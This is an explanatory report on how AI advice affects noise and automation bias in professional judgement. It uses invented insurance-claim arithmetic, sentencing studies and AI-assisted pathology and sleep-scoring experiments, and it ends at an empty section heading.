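# AI Advice in Professional Judgement: Noise, Automation Bias and the Effect of Governance

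## Bias, noise and AI advice in professional judgement

Professional judgement is a decision or estimate that a trained person makes on a case that rules alone do not settle, such as a diagnosis, a prison sentence or the value of an insurance claim. Professionals who look at the same case often disagree, and psychologists call the unwanted part of that disagreement noise. In many of these jobs, people now see an AI system's answer before they give their own. Seeing the same suggestion tends to bring their answers closer together. It can also lead them to accept a wrong suggestion, even when they have evidence that should make them doubt it. Researchers call this automation bias.

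An injury claim can show both effects. Suppose five claims handlers at one insurer receive the same file on a driver who hurt her back in a collision. The file holds her medical bills, a physiotherapist's notes and a letter from her lawyer. Each handler works alone and writes down what the claim is worth. Their figures are $80,000, $90,000, $110,000, $120,000 and $130,000. Suppose also that the right figure is $100,000, meaning the sum a court with all the facts would award.

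The insurer then introduces a valuation tool, and the same five handlers look at the file again. The tool gives a figure of 140 because it includes the cost of an operation that the driver cancelled. The cancellation letter is about forty pages into the file. Each handler moves halfway from their earlier figure to the tool's, giving 110, 115, 125, 130 and 135. A manager who looked only at the gap between the highest and lowest figures would see an improvement, from 50 to 25, although four of the five handlers are now further from 100 than before. Only the handler who began at 80 is closer, having gone from 20 too low to 10 too high.

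The numbers are invented, but insurers can buy tools of this sort. Verisk, which sells software to insurers, describes a product for bodily injury claims that shows adjusters (the American term for claims handlers) "recommended ranges" beside the damages and other claim details, and leaves the decision to them. Its marketing promises more consistent and more accurate evaluations. CCC, a competing supplier, also intends adjusters to make the decision. Bahnsen (2026) writes in *Auto Claims Payout Trends in the Age of Generative AI* that the aim is to help adjusters find evidence and assemble the claim, not to automate settlement decisions.

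### Bias, noise and total error

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, compared judgement to measurement in an interview with the bank UBS. He described it as assigning an object a value on a scale, where the value may be a probability, a size or a decision. The comparison is useful because measuring instruments go wrong in two ways that are easy to tell apart. Olivier Sibony, a professor of strategy, illustrated both with a bathroom scale in WBUR's *How To Cut Through The 'Noise' That Hinders Human Judgment* (2021). The scale is biased if it shows a pound too little on average, noisy if it shows a different number each time someone steps on it in quick succession, and it can be both.

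Bias in this statistical sense is the average error, in one direction, of a set of judgements. Noise is unwanted variation among judgements of the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) popularised these meanings in *Noise*. Some variation is acceptable, since nobody asks film critics to agree. Variation among an insurer's claims handlers is unwanted because a claim goes to whichever handler is free, and the claimant has no say in it. The Harvard Business Review article *Noise* describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm, where employees in the same role should have been interchangeable. The customer received two very different quotes and took the business to a competitor.

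A simple identity connects the two kinds of error to the total:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the handlers' squared errors. It splits in two because each handler's error is the average error of the group plus that handler's own difference from the group average. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term. The differences from the average add up to zero, so the cross term disappears when averaged over the handlers. The first-round figures from the claims office, with a true value of 100 and a mean of 106, work out as follows.

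| Judgement | Error (distance from 100) | Error squared | Distance from the mean (106) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20 | 400 | −26 | 676 |
| 90 | −10 | 100 | −16 | 256 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 4 | 16 |
| 120 | 20 | 400 | 14 | 196 |
| 130 | 30 | 900 | 24 | 576 |
| Average | 6 | 380 | 0 | 344 |

The bias is 6, and its square is 36. Noise squared is 344, so the noise (the standard deviation of the five figures) is about 18.5. The two squares add up to 380, the average of the squared errors.

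Noise makes up about nine-tenths of the total here. If the insurer knew about the bias and took 6 off every figure, the total would fall only from 380 to 344. If all five handlers instead agreed on 106, it would fall to 36, although nobody would have learned anything new about the claim. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Nesterak quotes Kahneman calling the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important. It treats noise and bias equally, and Kahneman suspected that noise was the larger of the two in many situations. The equation does not make agreement good in itself, however, since five handlers who all agreed on 140 would have no noise but a total error of 1,600.

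Squaring errors builds in three choices about how to weigh them. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel, which seems right, since overpaying one claimant does nothing for another whom the insurer underpaid. Large errors count for much more than small ones, so an error of 30 counts nine times as much as an error of 10. An estimate that is 20 too high also counts as much as one that is 20 too low. This last choice suits an insurer better than a cancer clinic, where missing a tumour is usually far worse than recalling a healthy patient for another scan. For a yes-or-no judgement with a known answer, coding yes as 1 and no as 0 makes the mean squared error on a case equal to the share of people who got it wrong. The identity still holds, but the total does not separate misses from false alarms, and in medicine one generally wants to know the rate of each.

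Applying the identity to many cases at once can also hide bias. A tool that prices back injuries 20 too high and neck injuries 20 too low may have no bias on average, yet it moves every handler's estimate in the wrong direction on every claim. It is safer to calculate bias² and noise² for each case separately and then average the totals.

Bias and noise are also detected differently. A single judgement never reveals noise, as Kahneman told Nesterak; it appears only when several people judge the same thing. An organisation can arrange this through a noise audit, which measures the scatter in their judgements and doesn't require knowing the right answer. Bias is an error relative to a true value, so measuring it requires knowing that value. After introducing AI advice, the insurer can see within a week that its handlers agree more than they used to, but it may need years of court awards to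 establish whether they now agree on the wrong figures. For some judgements, such as how long a prison sentence ought to be, no outcome ever shows whether the judgement was right.

### Two senses of "bias"

The word "bias" also has a psychological meaning, which is easy to confuse with the statistical one. Kahneman complained to UBS that people who speak of a psychological bias sometimes mean the mechanism in the mind that produces errors, "and that's not the same thing as an average error". Automation bias is a psychological bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tendency of users to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. The statistical effect of this tendency depends on what the AI got wrong and who followed its advice.

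If the valuation tool prices every back injury too high and all the handlers defer to it, their average rises and automation bias shows up as statistical bias. Now suppose that all five handlers would have said 100 if left alone, that the tool shows 140, and that three adopt its figure while two find the cancellation letter and stay at 100. The average is too high, so there is some statistical bias, but there is also new noise, which comes entirely from the difference between the handlers who deferred and those who checked. An insurer that looked for automation bias only in its average payout would miss this noise.

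### What professionals see on the screen

An AI reference point is a score, estimate, label or recommendation from an AI system that a professional sees before deciding. Examples include the 140 on the handlers' screen, a coloured box around a shadow on an X-ray, and a "high risk" label beside a defendant's name. Economists sometimes use "reference point" more narrowly. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the recommendation as a default, where a mistake made against it hurts the decision-maker more than the same mistake made in line with it. The broader definition applies regardless of why people move toward what they see.

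Four kinds of AI output matter most here. Risk scores are the oldest. A model finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict, say, whether a borrower will default or a defendant will fail to appear in court. Image readers mark or grade what they detect in a scan, and they make up most of medical AI. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 imaging tools on the American regulator's list of authorised AI devices, nearly 80% of the total. Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and draft or summarise documents. Agents carry out tasks of several steps without guidance at each one, such as researching regulations, drafting a document, finding problems in the draft and revising it.

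These outputs affect a group of professionals in different ways. A risk score is usually the same for everyone who opens the file. Two handlers who describe the same claim to a chat assistant in different words may receive different figures, which leaves them no common figure to converge on. An agent may deliver a finished settlement letter with the amount already in it, so a handler who disagrees has to revise completed work.

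AI use at work is now common, though daily use is less so. In August 2026, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 53% of US employees use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. Daily use was higher in finance (29%) and professional services (24%). Thomson Reuters (2026) surveyed more than 1,800 people in law, tax, audit, compliance and related fields across 62 countries, and found that 74% used AI tools several times a week. The company sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, so it has an interest in the result. Agents were still less common than generative AI at the start of the year. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 15% of respondents said their organisation used agents, while 40% said it used generative AI.

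Figures for overall AI use overstate how often AI advises on the judgement itself. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of responding doctors used AI in their practice for at least one purpose, up from 48% in 2024, but only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research. A summary gives doctors no verdict to move toward, but it can still shape their judgement, because a doctor who reads only the summary will not weigh what it left out.

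### Governance and the weight on the AI

Governance means the rules, incentives and duties that determine how an AI output enters a decision and who answers for the result. In the claims office it includes whether handlers must record their own figure before seeing the tool's, whether anyone checks their work and what that person sees, whether a manager must approve payments outside the recommended range, and who takes the blame when a settlement turns out badly. Some of it comes from law and some from company policy, and much of it is still being developed. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage, while 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from about a quarter in 2023. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, 34% of professionals admitted to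 using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, and an employer that does not know about such use cannot decide when staff should see the AI's answer.

Governance acts on how far people move toward the AI's answer. The weight on the AI, w, is the fraction of the distance from their own answer to the AI's that they move, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The handler who went from 80 to 110 when the screen showed 140 covered 30 of the 60 in between, so w was 0.5. This movement reduced noise because five people each moved toward the same answer, but it also caused the new errors because that answer was wrong, as the file showed.

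If the tool had left out the cancelled operation and shown 100, the handlers, giving it the same weight of 0.5, would have answered 90, 95, 105, 110 and 115, and each of their errors would have halved. The gap between the highest and lowest answers would again have been 25, so nobody could tell from the scatter alone which round had the better advice.

The average weight is also not enough to judge how well people use advice. Suppose two offices use a tool that is right on half its claims and badly wrong on the other half. Handlers in the first office always move halfway toward the tool's figure. Those in the second adopt the figure when it is right and ignore it when the file gives them reason to. The average w is 0.5 in both offices. The second office gets the good claims exactly right and does no worse on the bad ones than it would without the tool, while the first carries half of the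 tool's error into every bad claim. No real office sorts good advice from bad this cleanly, so the practical question about any form of governance is whether it leads people to move toward the AI's answer when it is right and hold back when it is wrong. Requiring handlers to justify every departure from the tool in writing, for instance, could well raise w whether the tool is right or wrong.

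## How much professionals disagree, and when disagreement is a fault

### Running a noise audit

To run a noise audit, an organisation writes a few realistic cases and asks many of its professionals to judge the same cases independently. Beforehand, the organisers ask managers how far apart they expect the answers to be, because a wrong guess makes the result harder to dismiss.

The best-known audit took place at an insurance company. In an interview with Frueh (2022), Kahneman described giving the same cases to a large number of underwriters, who set premiums. Claims adjusters likewise valued identical claims. The measure of disagreement is the difference between two randomly chosen people's figures, divided by the average of the two, as a first-person account in Thingfinder's *So that's noise, and you find variability* (2018) explains. Premiums of $950 and $1,050 differ by 10% on this measure,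 and premiums of $725 and $1,275 differ by 55%.

The second pair is typical of what the audit found. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of the book *Noise*, gives the median difference as 55% between underwriters and 43% between adjusters. When 828 senior executives from various industries were asked how much variation they expected, their median answer was 10%. The adjusters' figure is less settled than the underwriters', since Kahneman put it at about 58% in an interview quoted in *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (Conversable Economist, 2019). Either figure is at least four times what the executives expected. The five invented claims handlers, whose first-round figures ran from 80 to 130, have a median difference of only about 24%.

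A senior executive at the company guessed that noise in underwriting cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because high quotes drove customers away and contracts priced too low lost money. Nobody there had noticed the problem. Kahneman told Frueh that underwriters never find out whether they set the right premium, but grow more confident anyway because they begin to agree with their own earlier decisions.

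### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Two handlers can disagree because one is more generous across the board, or because they react differently to particular claims. The first difference is level noise and the second is pattern noise. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the formula that connects them:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is the total scatter among an organisation's professionals. A small example, again in thousands of dollars, shows how the formula divides it.

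| | Back injury | Neck injury | Handler's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler A | 90 | 130 | 110 |
| Handler B | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Average | 110 | 130 | 120 |

Each handler's average is 10 away from the overall average of 120, so level noise² is 100. If the handlers differed only in generosity, B would be 20 above A on both claims. They are actually 40 apart on the back injury and agree on the neck injury, so each figure is 10 away from what we would expect given the handler's general level. Pattern noise² is therefore also 100, and the two sum to 200. A direct calculation gives the same total, since the squared distance from the claim's average is 400 for both back-injury figures and 0 for both neck-injury figures, which averages 200.

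Wahid and colleagues give examples from their own field, radiation oncology. One oncologist may consistently outline a larger area for treatment than another, which is level noise. Pattern noise appears when oncologists respond differently to particular types of tumour. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements from passing causes such as tiredness. Fingerprint examiners, for instance, sometimes change their conclusions when they see the same prints again weeks later. The formula counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, and an audit that shows each case only once cannot separate the two. If handler A said 90 for the back injury on a bad morning but would normally say 110, this would show only if A assessed the same file again weeks later.

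### How far judges differ on the same defendant

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from American judges who volunteered to test themselves. In 1974, fifty federal trial judges from the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, sentenced the same defendants on paper for *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974). Each week for six weeks, they received five presentence reports, the background files that probation officers prepare. The first twenty reports came from real cases, with names and places changed, and the organisers chose them to reflect the circuit's ordinary work.

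In the first case, an extortion, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years in prison plus a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison at all. Partridge and Eldridge still found this disagreement in 12 cases after setting aside the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each, so a few eccentric judges do not explain it.

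Most of the noise was pattern noise. Only two judges were consistently severe and only one consistently lenient. Of the 29 judges whose average severity was close to the middle, 26 had given one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another. The U.S. Sentencing Commission later described judges in this study who were lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, and others who did the reverse. Partridge and Eldridge found no groups of judges whose severity rose and fell together. Judges with long experience on the bench did not agree more closely on sentences.

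Readers have sometimes taken more from the study than it can support. The strategy+business review gives "from five to 18 years" as the range for bank robbers, but those numbers come from one robber's file, and Partridge and Eldridge had warned against reading them as the range for the crime. They also considered whether judges take less care when no real person goes to prison, which would exaggerate the disagreement. The experiment could also have understated it, because every judge read the same probation officer's account, whereas in real courts different officers describe similar defendants differently. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the experiment was a reasonable approximation of sentencing in the circuit's courtrooms.

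In two further cases, half the judges received a file with a recommended sentence signed by a fictitious probation officer, which is similar to an AI reference point. The other half received no recommendation. The recommendation made no statistically significant difference to the sentences, although the test could detect only large effects. Professionals evidently don't converge on a suggestion just because they see it.

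A larger survey allows a rough division of disagreement into level and pattern noise. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the answers of 208 federal judges to sixteen invented cases, each described by the same seven kinds of fact. The facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms. The judge's general severity (level noise) accounted for 21%, and the remaining 34% (pattern noise) came from interactions, mostly judges giving different weight to the same fact. Kahneman and colleagues report that the average sentence was seven years and that two judges picked at random differed by an average of three and a half years.

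Real sentences also vary by judge. In *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, TRAC, a research centre that analyses American government records, compared 873 federal judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, judges' typical sentences differed by 16 months or more, and in seven they matched exactly. The judges sentenced different defendants, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their cases. The paper experiments are artificial, but they rule out that explanation.

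### Models that beat the judge they copy

A fixed formula always returns the same answer for the same facts, so it has no occasion noise. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules across about twenty studies. The rules did as well or better in all but one.

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg compared clinicians with formulas that imitated them. Twenty-nine clinicians had used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians, with an average correlation with the diagnoses of 0.31, compared with 0.28.

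To see how this can happen, imagine a handler who tends to value injury claims at three times the medical bills but drifts well above or below that from day to day. A formula fitted to a few hundred of the handler's past valuations recovers the "three times" and averages out the drift. It keeps the handler's policy, including any bias in it, and drops the inconsistency. Psychologists express this with the lens model equation, which in its short form is:

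accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the facts predicts the truth, Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's judgements, and G is how closely those two sums agree. Without its last term, the equation multiplies the three, so a judge with G at 0.8, Rₑ at 0.6 and Rₛ at 0.75 has an accuracy of 0.36. Replacing the judge with the weighted sum that predicts their judgements raises Rₛ to 1 and accuracy to 0.48. The last term covers anything valid that the judge picks up and the weighted sum misses. When that term is large enough, the judge is more accurate than the weighted sum.

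Robyn Dawes showed that even a poor copy can match the judge. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he reported that formulas with random weights matched or beat the average judge in several sets of data, as long as each fact moved the prediction in the right direction. Formulas that gave every fact equal weight did better still. The judges knew which facts mattered and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but their finer weighting added little.

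*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing human judges with formulas in general, not just formulas that copy particular judges. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Many comparisons were close to a tie, and human judges were clearly ahead in 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

A formula trained on outcomes can correct a judge's bias as well as the noise. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) discusses one that learned to predict risk in bail cases and outperformed judges, who did poorly with the highest-risk defendants. By following it, the strictest judges could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing only 48.2% as many people. Consistency alone would not have achieved this, because a formula that copied a strict judge would have repeated that judge's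 mistakes about risk. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) writes that algorithms prevent unequal treatment by eliminating noise, but can perpetuate discrimination present in their inputs.

### The case for keeping some variation

*Noise* devotes its final chapters to seven objections to reducing noise, among them the expense, the errors that crude rules introduce, the loss of dignity and the danger of freezing moral values. Its main reply is that most of these count against particular methods of reducing noise. If a rigid rule produces absurd results, an organisation can try a looser guideline or average several independent opinions. The book concludes that reducing noise remains "a worthy and even an urgent goal". Kahneman was more tentative with Frueh, calling the book "premature" and conceding that researchers had not tested a fair amount of its advice.

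Local knowledge is the most practical reason to let professionals differ. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula predicts with high confidence that he will go this Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Kahneman accepted that critical information like this, which he called a "deal-breaker", should override the usual procedure. He was much more suspicious of details that are not decisive but give people a feeling about the case, because people tend to weigh them badly. A noise audit gives everyone the same file, so it cannot measure what professionals learn outside it. A handler who has met the claimant may have good reason to differ from colleagues, but this doesn't justify the 43% gap between adjusters who read the same file.

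The economist John Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, denies that a right sentence exists, because punishment has several purposes and reasonable judges balance them differently. Clancy and colleagues' results support him. They asked judges what they hoped to achieve with a sentence, and in most of the sixteen cases no single goal won a majority. Judges who aimed at rehabilitation tended to give shorter prison terms than those who wanted to keep the offender from committing more crimes. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) points out that the book exempts such evaluative judgements from its error equation (the sum of squared bias and squared noise), since they have no true value to measure error against. Without a true value, there is no particular reason to treat the average sentence as correct, and moving judges toward it cannot count as reducing error.

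The variation in sentences may still be unfair. Partridge and Eldridge defined disparity as a departure from the principle that a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge he gets, and that principle does not assume that a correct sentence exists. A legislature can openly debate whether to favour rehabilitation or deterrence, but if the choice is left to whichever judge is free, chance decides it for each defendant.

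Kay also defends variation as a source of learning, since a profession whose members all work the same way will not discover a better way. But learning requires somebody to compare results, and Kahneman's underwriters never learned whether their premiums were right. Kay also notes that customers shop around, so an insurer is likely to win the business it has underpriced. This is a reason for a single firm to worry about noise, because if its quotes are scattered, some will be too low. Kay's stronger example is the financial crisis, before which banks and regulators had replaced experienced bankers' judgement with scientific risk models based on historical data that no longer applied. Kahneman's answer to the general point was to keep the diversity but move it earlier, gathering independent views from people with different backgrounds before settling on one decision.

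People also want a person to consider their case. For Kay, respect for human dignity requires treating everyone as an individual. He cites the algorithm that England's examining boards used to replace human assessment during the pandemic, which the government abandoned within days of the results. Professionals dislike uniformity too. Kahneman said that judges feel threatened by the mere suggestion of it, and he saw a real risk of "demoralization and bureaucratization". The economist Arnold Kling argues in a review for Econlib that tight rules may put off the open-minded people whom the book wants organisations to recruit. These drawbacks are real, but people can be heard individually without making the results unpredictable. A claims handler can listen to the injured driver, add whatever the file lacks, and then value the claim on the same scale as everyone else.

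### What a noise audit cannot show

A noise audit does not need a correct answer, so it cannot detect mistakes that everyone shares. Conversable Economist quotes Kahneman as saying he expected that averaging the views of twelve underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. An audit of those twelve would not detect that bias.

The usual percentage measure of disagreement can fall even as judgements get worse. Suppose the five claims handlers, who first valued a claim worth 100 at 80, 90, 110, 120 and 130, all raise their figures by 40. The differences between them stay the same, but each is now divided by a larger average, so the median difference falls from about 24% to about 17%. Their mean squared error rises from 380 to 2,460.

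## How an AI suggestion brings professionals closer together

### Why people move toward a suggestion

A number can shift people's judgement even when they know it is irrelevant to the case. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in 1974. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts a later experiment in which legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence, and their sentences moved toward the number they had rolled. The paper also describes a similar test of Jev, an AI decision model. Adding a line with the total of two dice before a shoplifting case shifted Jev's answers in the same direction. A figure in a lawyer's letter might therefore sway both a claims handler and the tool advising them.

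An AI suggestion usually contains real information, so people have good reason to move toward it. Suppose a handler values a claim at 90, the tool shows 120 and the right figure is 100. Splitting the difference gives 105, which is closer than either because the two errors lie on opposite sides and partly cancel. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), moving about halfway is generally a sensible response to well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. A tool that works from the same file as the handler is not fully independent, so the two may share errors. Anchoring and deliberate averaging both leave the final answer between the person's own estimate and the AI's, so researchers cannot distinguish them from those three figures alone.

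Suggestions also direct attention. If a tool puts a box around a shadow on a scan, several readers will start in the same place and weigh the same evidence. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), by Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, describes an extreme case among professionals searching overnight recordings for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. One participant looked only at the moments the AI had flagged and finished in 5 minutes, compared with a median of 18 for that task. Two people who worked this way would agree on every stretch the AI had not flagged, because neither would have looked at it.

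Finally, accepting a figure takes less effort than working one out. A busy handler may check only whether the tool's 110 looks plausible, without adding up the bills. If everyone does this, the answers cluster around 110 because nobody has made a fresh estimate. Time saved is only weak evidence that handlers are skipping the estimate, however, since a tool can also take over mechanical work that needed little thought.

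### Measuring the weight

Whatever the cause, the weight on the AI measures the movement:

w = (final − own) / (AI − own)

A handler who moves from 80 to 104 when the AI shows 110 has a w of 0.8. Harvey and Fischer introduced this measure in 1997 under the name "weight of advice".

Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and a study of general practitioners who gave an AI's cancer-risk estimates a weight of about 0.54. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated weights of 0.65 on a company's AI, 0.55 on a personal AI and 0.55 on a human expert. The estimates were imprecise, with a range of 0.42 to 0.79 for the company's AI. When participants saw both AI forecasts together, they gave them weights of 0.37 and 0.28. These also add up to 0.65, so the weight on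 the second AI seems to have come mostly from the first, while the weight on the participants' own forecasts stayed at 0.35.

The measure w is undefined when the AI's figure equals the person's own, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. A handler who starts at 108, sees 110 and settles on 104 has a w of −2, although the change is small. Researchers often raise values below 0 to 0 and lower values above 1 to 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. Calculating w also requires the person's initial answer, which most workplaces never record. Labels such as "benign" have no halfway point, so the nearest equivalent is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

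### Why the spread shrinks

Rearranging the definition gives each final answer as a mixture of two figures:

final = (1 − w) × own + w × AI

Take two handlers who see the same AI figure and give it the same weight. The last term is identical for both, so it disappears when we subtract one final answer from the other:

difference in final answers = (1 − w) × difference in own answers

This holds for every pair, so the spread shrinks to (1 − w) times its former size. In the table, the five invented claims handlers each give the tool's suggestion a weight of 0.8, first when it is 110 and then when it is 200.

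| Own figure | Final answer if the AI shows 110 | Final answer if the AI shows 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 104 | 176 |
| 90 | 106 | 178 |
| 110 | 110 | 182 |
| 120 | 112 | 184 |
| 130 | 114 | 186 |
| Gap between highest and lowest: 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation: 18.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Both tools reduce the spread to a fifth of its original size. The calculation does not use the claim's correct value, 100, so a badly wrong tool produces as much agreement as one that is nearly right.

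Real people give different weights to the same suggestion, and this can undo the effect. If their weights are unrelated to their first answers, the result is:

new noise² = (1 − average w)² × old noise² + (spread of w)² × (old noise² + gap²)

The spread of w is the standard deviation of people's weights, and the gap is the distance between the AI's figure and the average of their own answers. The first term is the shrinkage in the table. The second grows with the gap, because a handler who trusts the tool and one who ignores it give very different final answers when the tool's figure is far from both their own answers. Suppose the five handlers' weights average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the tool shows 110, close to their average of 106, noise falls from 18.5 to about 11. If it shows 200, noise rises to about 30.

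People also respond differently to advice that confirms what they think and advice that contradicts it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability that a person in a picture was over 21, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their estimate. In 98.1% of cases, they moved toward the recommendation or left their estimate unchanged. Their estimates could still end up further apart. If the AI's answer is "over 21", one person might go from 70% to 85% while another stays at 40%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 45 although neither has moved away from the AI's answer.

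### Experiments with and without AI

Experiments on labels need a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Two pathologists who each call nine slides in ten benign would agree on 82% of slides even if they assigned the labels at random. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two actually agree on 91% of slides, kappa is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, and Fleiss' kappa is used for larger groups.

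The largest increase in agreement comes from lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases twice, once with an AI prediction and once without, in random order and with a four-week break in between. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 without the AI and 0.76 with it. For frozen sections, which pathologists must read while the patient is still in surgery, it rose from 0.37 to 0.62. Median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76 with the AI.

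Most of this agreement was on the right diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake. The AI's influence explains only some of these matches, since in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without it.

Agreement rose less when pathologists had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's. In *iSight* (2026), by Leiby, Yao and colleagues, eight pathologists judged where a protein appeared in 200 images of stained tissue, how strongly and in how many cells. They then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own. Average Cohen's kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on the 100 images from a public protein atlas, and from 0.74 to 0.76 on the 100 from Stanford. Agreement rose more on the atlas images, where pathologists who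 disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about 27% of the time, compared with about 19% on the Stanford images.

Accuracy on the atlas images rose by only two to four percentage points and stayed below the AI's. Leiby and colleagues suggest that people anchor on their first judgement and are reluctant to change it. The Stanford images had no reference answers, so it is unknown whether the extra agreement there made the judgements more accurate.

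Kraft and colleagues had eight professional sleep scorers mark arousals on their own, then revise their marks using an AI's suggestions. Doctors mainly use the number of arousals, so the study measured scatter by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scorers' counts divided by their average. When the AI explained its suggestions, this coefficient fell from 0.47 to either 0.37 (in the paper's results section) or 0.35 (in its discussion). Without explanations, it fell only from 0.53 to 0.51. Each comparison used part of one patient's overnight recording, so the difference between them is tentative.

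The coefficient can also fall because the average rises, and the average rose here because scorers who consulted the AI added many arousals and deleted few. Scorers marked an average of 107 arousals in total across the two recordings before the AI and 154 after it. The standard deviation also grew, from about 48 to 65. One scorer, who already had by far the longest list, added most of the AI's suggestions and moved further from the others. Among the other seven, the standard deviation fell from about 24 to 16.

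With the AI, the scorers' average F1 score, which penalises both false and missed arousals, rose from 0.42 to 0.56 against the clinic's own markings. The AI was trained on those markings, so its suggestions moved the scorers toward one clinic's way of marking arousals. Their average score against a mixed expert consensus was 0.57 with and without the AI. That consensus combined the unaided markings of all eight scorers with those of the clinic's original scorer.

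A similar pattern appears in video labelling, although the participants were university volunteers, not professionals. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 people to mark events in ambiguous clips and label them normal or abnormal. Agreement between pairs was 0.62 without AI suggestions and 0.67 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Alignment with the group's consensus barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64. With suggestions, the volunteers worked 23% faster but still changed most of the suggested segments, leaving only 24% as they were and relabelling half. They agreed more closely on when events began and ended, but the variety of labels hardly changed, and they differed more than before on how many segments a clip should have.

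### Thin evidence outside medicine

Comparable experiments in underwriting, claims handling and lending are hard to find. The arithmetic of w applies in those fields too, but the size of the effect among real claims handlers has to be inferred largely from small groups of pathologists and sleep scorers. In law, researchers have mostly studied how far judges follow risk scores, and *Man and machine* (2026) describes the effect in laboratory studies as modest.

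Research on marking usually compares AI with human markers and seldom measures how markers change their marks when they see the AI's, but it gives some idea of what they would converge on. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared language models with three examiners marking Thai bar-exam essays. The examiners disagreed mainly over one point that the marking rules didn't cover. With the three affected items removed, agreement was similar among the examiners (0.73) and among the models (0.79). On the disputed items, 22 of 26 models marked in or near the range of two of the examiners, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. If all three examiners used such a model, their disagreement would probably shrink because the third moved towards the other two, although the rules don't establish that the third was wrong.

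A consistent tool may also give little information about the work it assesses. In *Human or AI?* (2025), an AI marking students' design work gave almost everything about 4.0. On one comparison, it matched the instructor's mark only 20% of the time, with a kappa slightly below zero. Markers who moved toward 4.0 would agree more with each other but learn almost nothing about the work.

### When the AI's answers vary

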